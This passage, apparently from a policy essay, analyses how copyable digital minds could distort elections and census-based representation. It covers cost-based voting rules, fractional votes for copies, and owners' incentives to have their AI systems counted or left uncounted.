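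Liad Wagman and Conitzer reached a more hopeful result in the same year by assuming that each extra vote costs something. An extra vote is not worth casting if its cost, as a share of what winning is worth to the voter, is greater than the chance of winning it adds. If a vote costs 1 per cent of what winning is worth, a rule can safely add one percentage point to a candidate's chance for each vote of her lead. Tied candidates each have a 50 per cent chance, so a lead of 50 votes makes a candidate certain to win. They proved that, as the number of voters grows, the best rule of this kind becomes almost certain to elect the majority's choice between two candidates. But this no longer holds if voters can share the cost of extra votes, and a rule that resists groups who do so picks the majority's choice much less often.

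A controller who makes copies of a digital mind to vote for his candidate is much like a person who votes under many false names. An election official could catch the person with false names, but each copy might be a real and separate voter under the law. In that case checking identities would not help, and the protection would have to come from the cost of each copy.

Suppose winning an election is worth $48 million to a controller, and a copy of a digital mind can vote after running for one day, which costs him $48. To give him no reason to make copies, a voting rule would have to ensure that each extra vote raised his chance of winning by no more than one in a million. Such a rule would need a lead of 500,000 votes to make the winner certain, and in a county with 12,000 voters its result would be close to a coin toss. If copies had to run for a year before voting, the rule would need a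 lead of only about 1,370 votes. A longer waiting period therefore helps small elections most, but it gets weaker as computing becomes cheaper.

### Giving copies less weight

Governments could also count each copy as less than one person. The three-fifths clause did this to slaves, though not to discourage slaveholding. If a digital mind counted as a hundredth of a person, gaining one seat would take about 76 million minds, and running them for a one-day count would cost $3.65 billion at one accelerator each. If the cost of running a mind fell a hundredfold, the total would drop back to $36.5 million, so governments would need to revise any fixed discount regularly.

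Shulman and Bostrom's own suggestion, that someone who duplicated himself might have to share his vote with the copies, does not have this weakness. If he made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, and the group would have no more voting power than he started with, however cheap copying became. The same principle could apply to House seats if the census counted a person and all his copies as one person.

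Dividing a vote among copies works best when the original is a human voter. A company has no vote to divide, so minds it designed from scratch would inherit none, even if they lived independently for fifty years. Copies of copies would hold smaller and smaller fractions of a vote because of choices they had no part in. Officials would also have to trace each mind's ancestry, and a company could try to hide that ancestry by changing the copies slightly.

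Bostrom and Shulman accept that unequal political power needs a justification. They suggest that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. But they do not think equal status always requires equal treatment, and they give illegal copies as a case where practical reasons might justify a difference. Treating the copies unequally would penalize them for their maker's offence, which seems hard to defend unless it prevents such offences.

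Shulman and Bostrom's other option is to regulate the creation of minds. In their 2020 paper, they ask what would happen if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. They expect that governments would ration births or require parents to post a bond to cover a child's needs. A quota on digital minds would limit the number of new voters. It would also let legislators decide how many to add, and they would have the same interest in that number as politicians who draw district lines around prisons.

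The essay on the propositions objects that rights and consent are the wrong starting point, because they suit beings whose motives came from evolution, whereas a digital mind's maker chooses what it wants, including what it will agree to. One of the propositions' two authors replied that the text was the outline of an abandoned book, and that reasoning from analogy probably works poorly here, though reasoning from first principles might be as bad. The objection is strongest against another of Shulman and Bostrom's ideas, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to protect humans. This might keep humans safe, but whoever designed those minds would in effect decide every election.

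### Why owners might not want their minds counted

A company that reported a million digital minds to the government might be admitting that it had a million workers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that makers must consider the welfare of any AI with moral status, and should not use one for work without its informed consent if it can give it. They add that society might owe AI systems compensation for the restrictions it places on them for safety, or for the benefits they bring. They also expect that laws on minimum wages and working conditions might come to apply to work done by AI systems. If each mind brought obligations like these, an owner would have reason to understate the number. Similarly, in 1783 states with many slaves had reason to want each slave to count for less, because the count would have set each state's share of federal expenses.

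Even small costs would outweigh the representational credit. On the assumptions above, a seat worth $100 million gives each mind a credit of $131. A wage of one and a half cents for every hour of a year would cancel that credit, as would a tax of $200 per mind.

Recognition would also undermine the cheapest way to gain a seat, which depends on deleting the copies after census day. If the law regarded 761,169 digital minds as persons, deleting them might be mass killing. The owner might have to keep them running, at $13.3 billion a year, or at least store them so that someone could revive them later. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if software were conscious, the ordinary practice of replacing old versions with new ones would produce enormous numbers of short lives. They think minds able to live long but likely to die young might have an especially strong claim to resources.

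These costs disappear if minds count without having rights. Slaveholding states gained seats by counting enslaved people, who could not claim wages, and prison towns gain money by counting prisoners who cannot vote. An owner of digital minds would likewise do best if the census treated them as residents and labour laws treated them as equipment. *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), a reply to Calo, makes a similar prediction, arguing that people will treat robots and AI systems as persons for some purposes and as objects for others, often opportunistically.

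Some owners may want their systems to have a limited legal status for a different reason, which is to reduce their own liability. The Regulatory Review warns that companies could use claims about AI's moral status to resist regulation or to shift liability onto their products. *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that some legal scholars think it may soon be necessary to pursue the AI itself as well as the company that made it. A status like a corporation's would make that possible without adding anyone to a census or an electorate, so it could benefit an owner who had no interest in seats.

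Owners might also find cheap ways to meet their duties. The critical essay asks what an AI that wanted only to serve its principal would buy with its pay. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds whose wishes would be trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that someone press a red button at least once. A company could design minds that asked for almost nothing and consented to everything, then report all of them to the census. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable protection when the maker has engineered it. The duties would discourage owners from padding the count only if the law set them regardless of what the minds had been made to want, for example as a minimum wage or a minimum lifespan.

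No owner is known to have asked a government to count its AI systems. The review of state bills found virtually no organised opposition to the bills, though companies that expected to gain from recognition would have had a reason to object. AI companies may have stayed silent because they think recognition would hurt them more than help them, or only because nobody has yet offered them anything in return for it.
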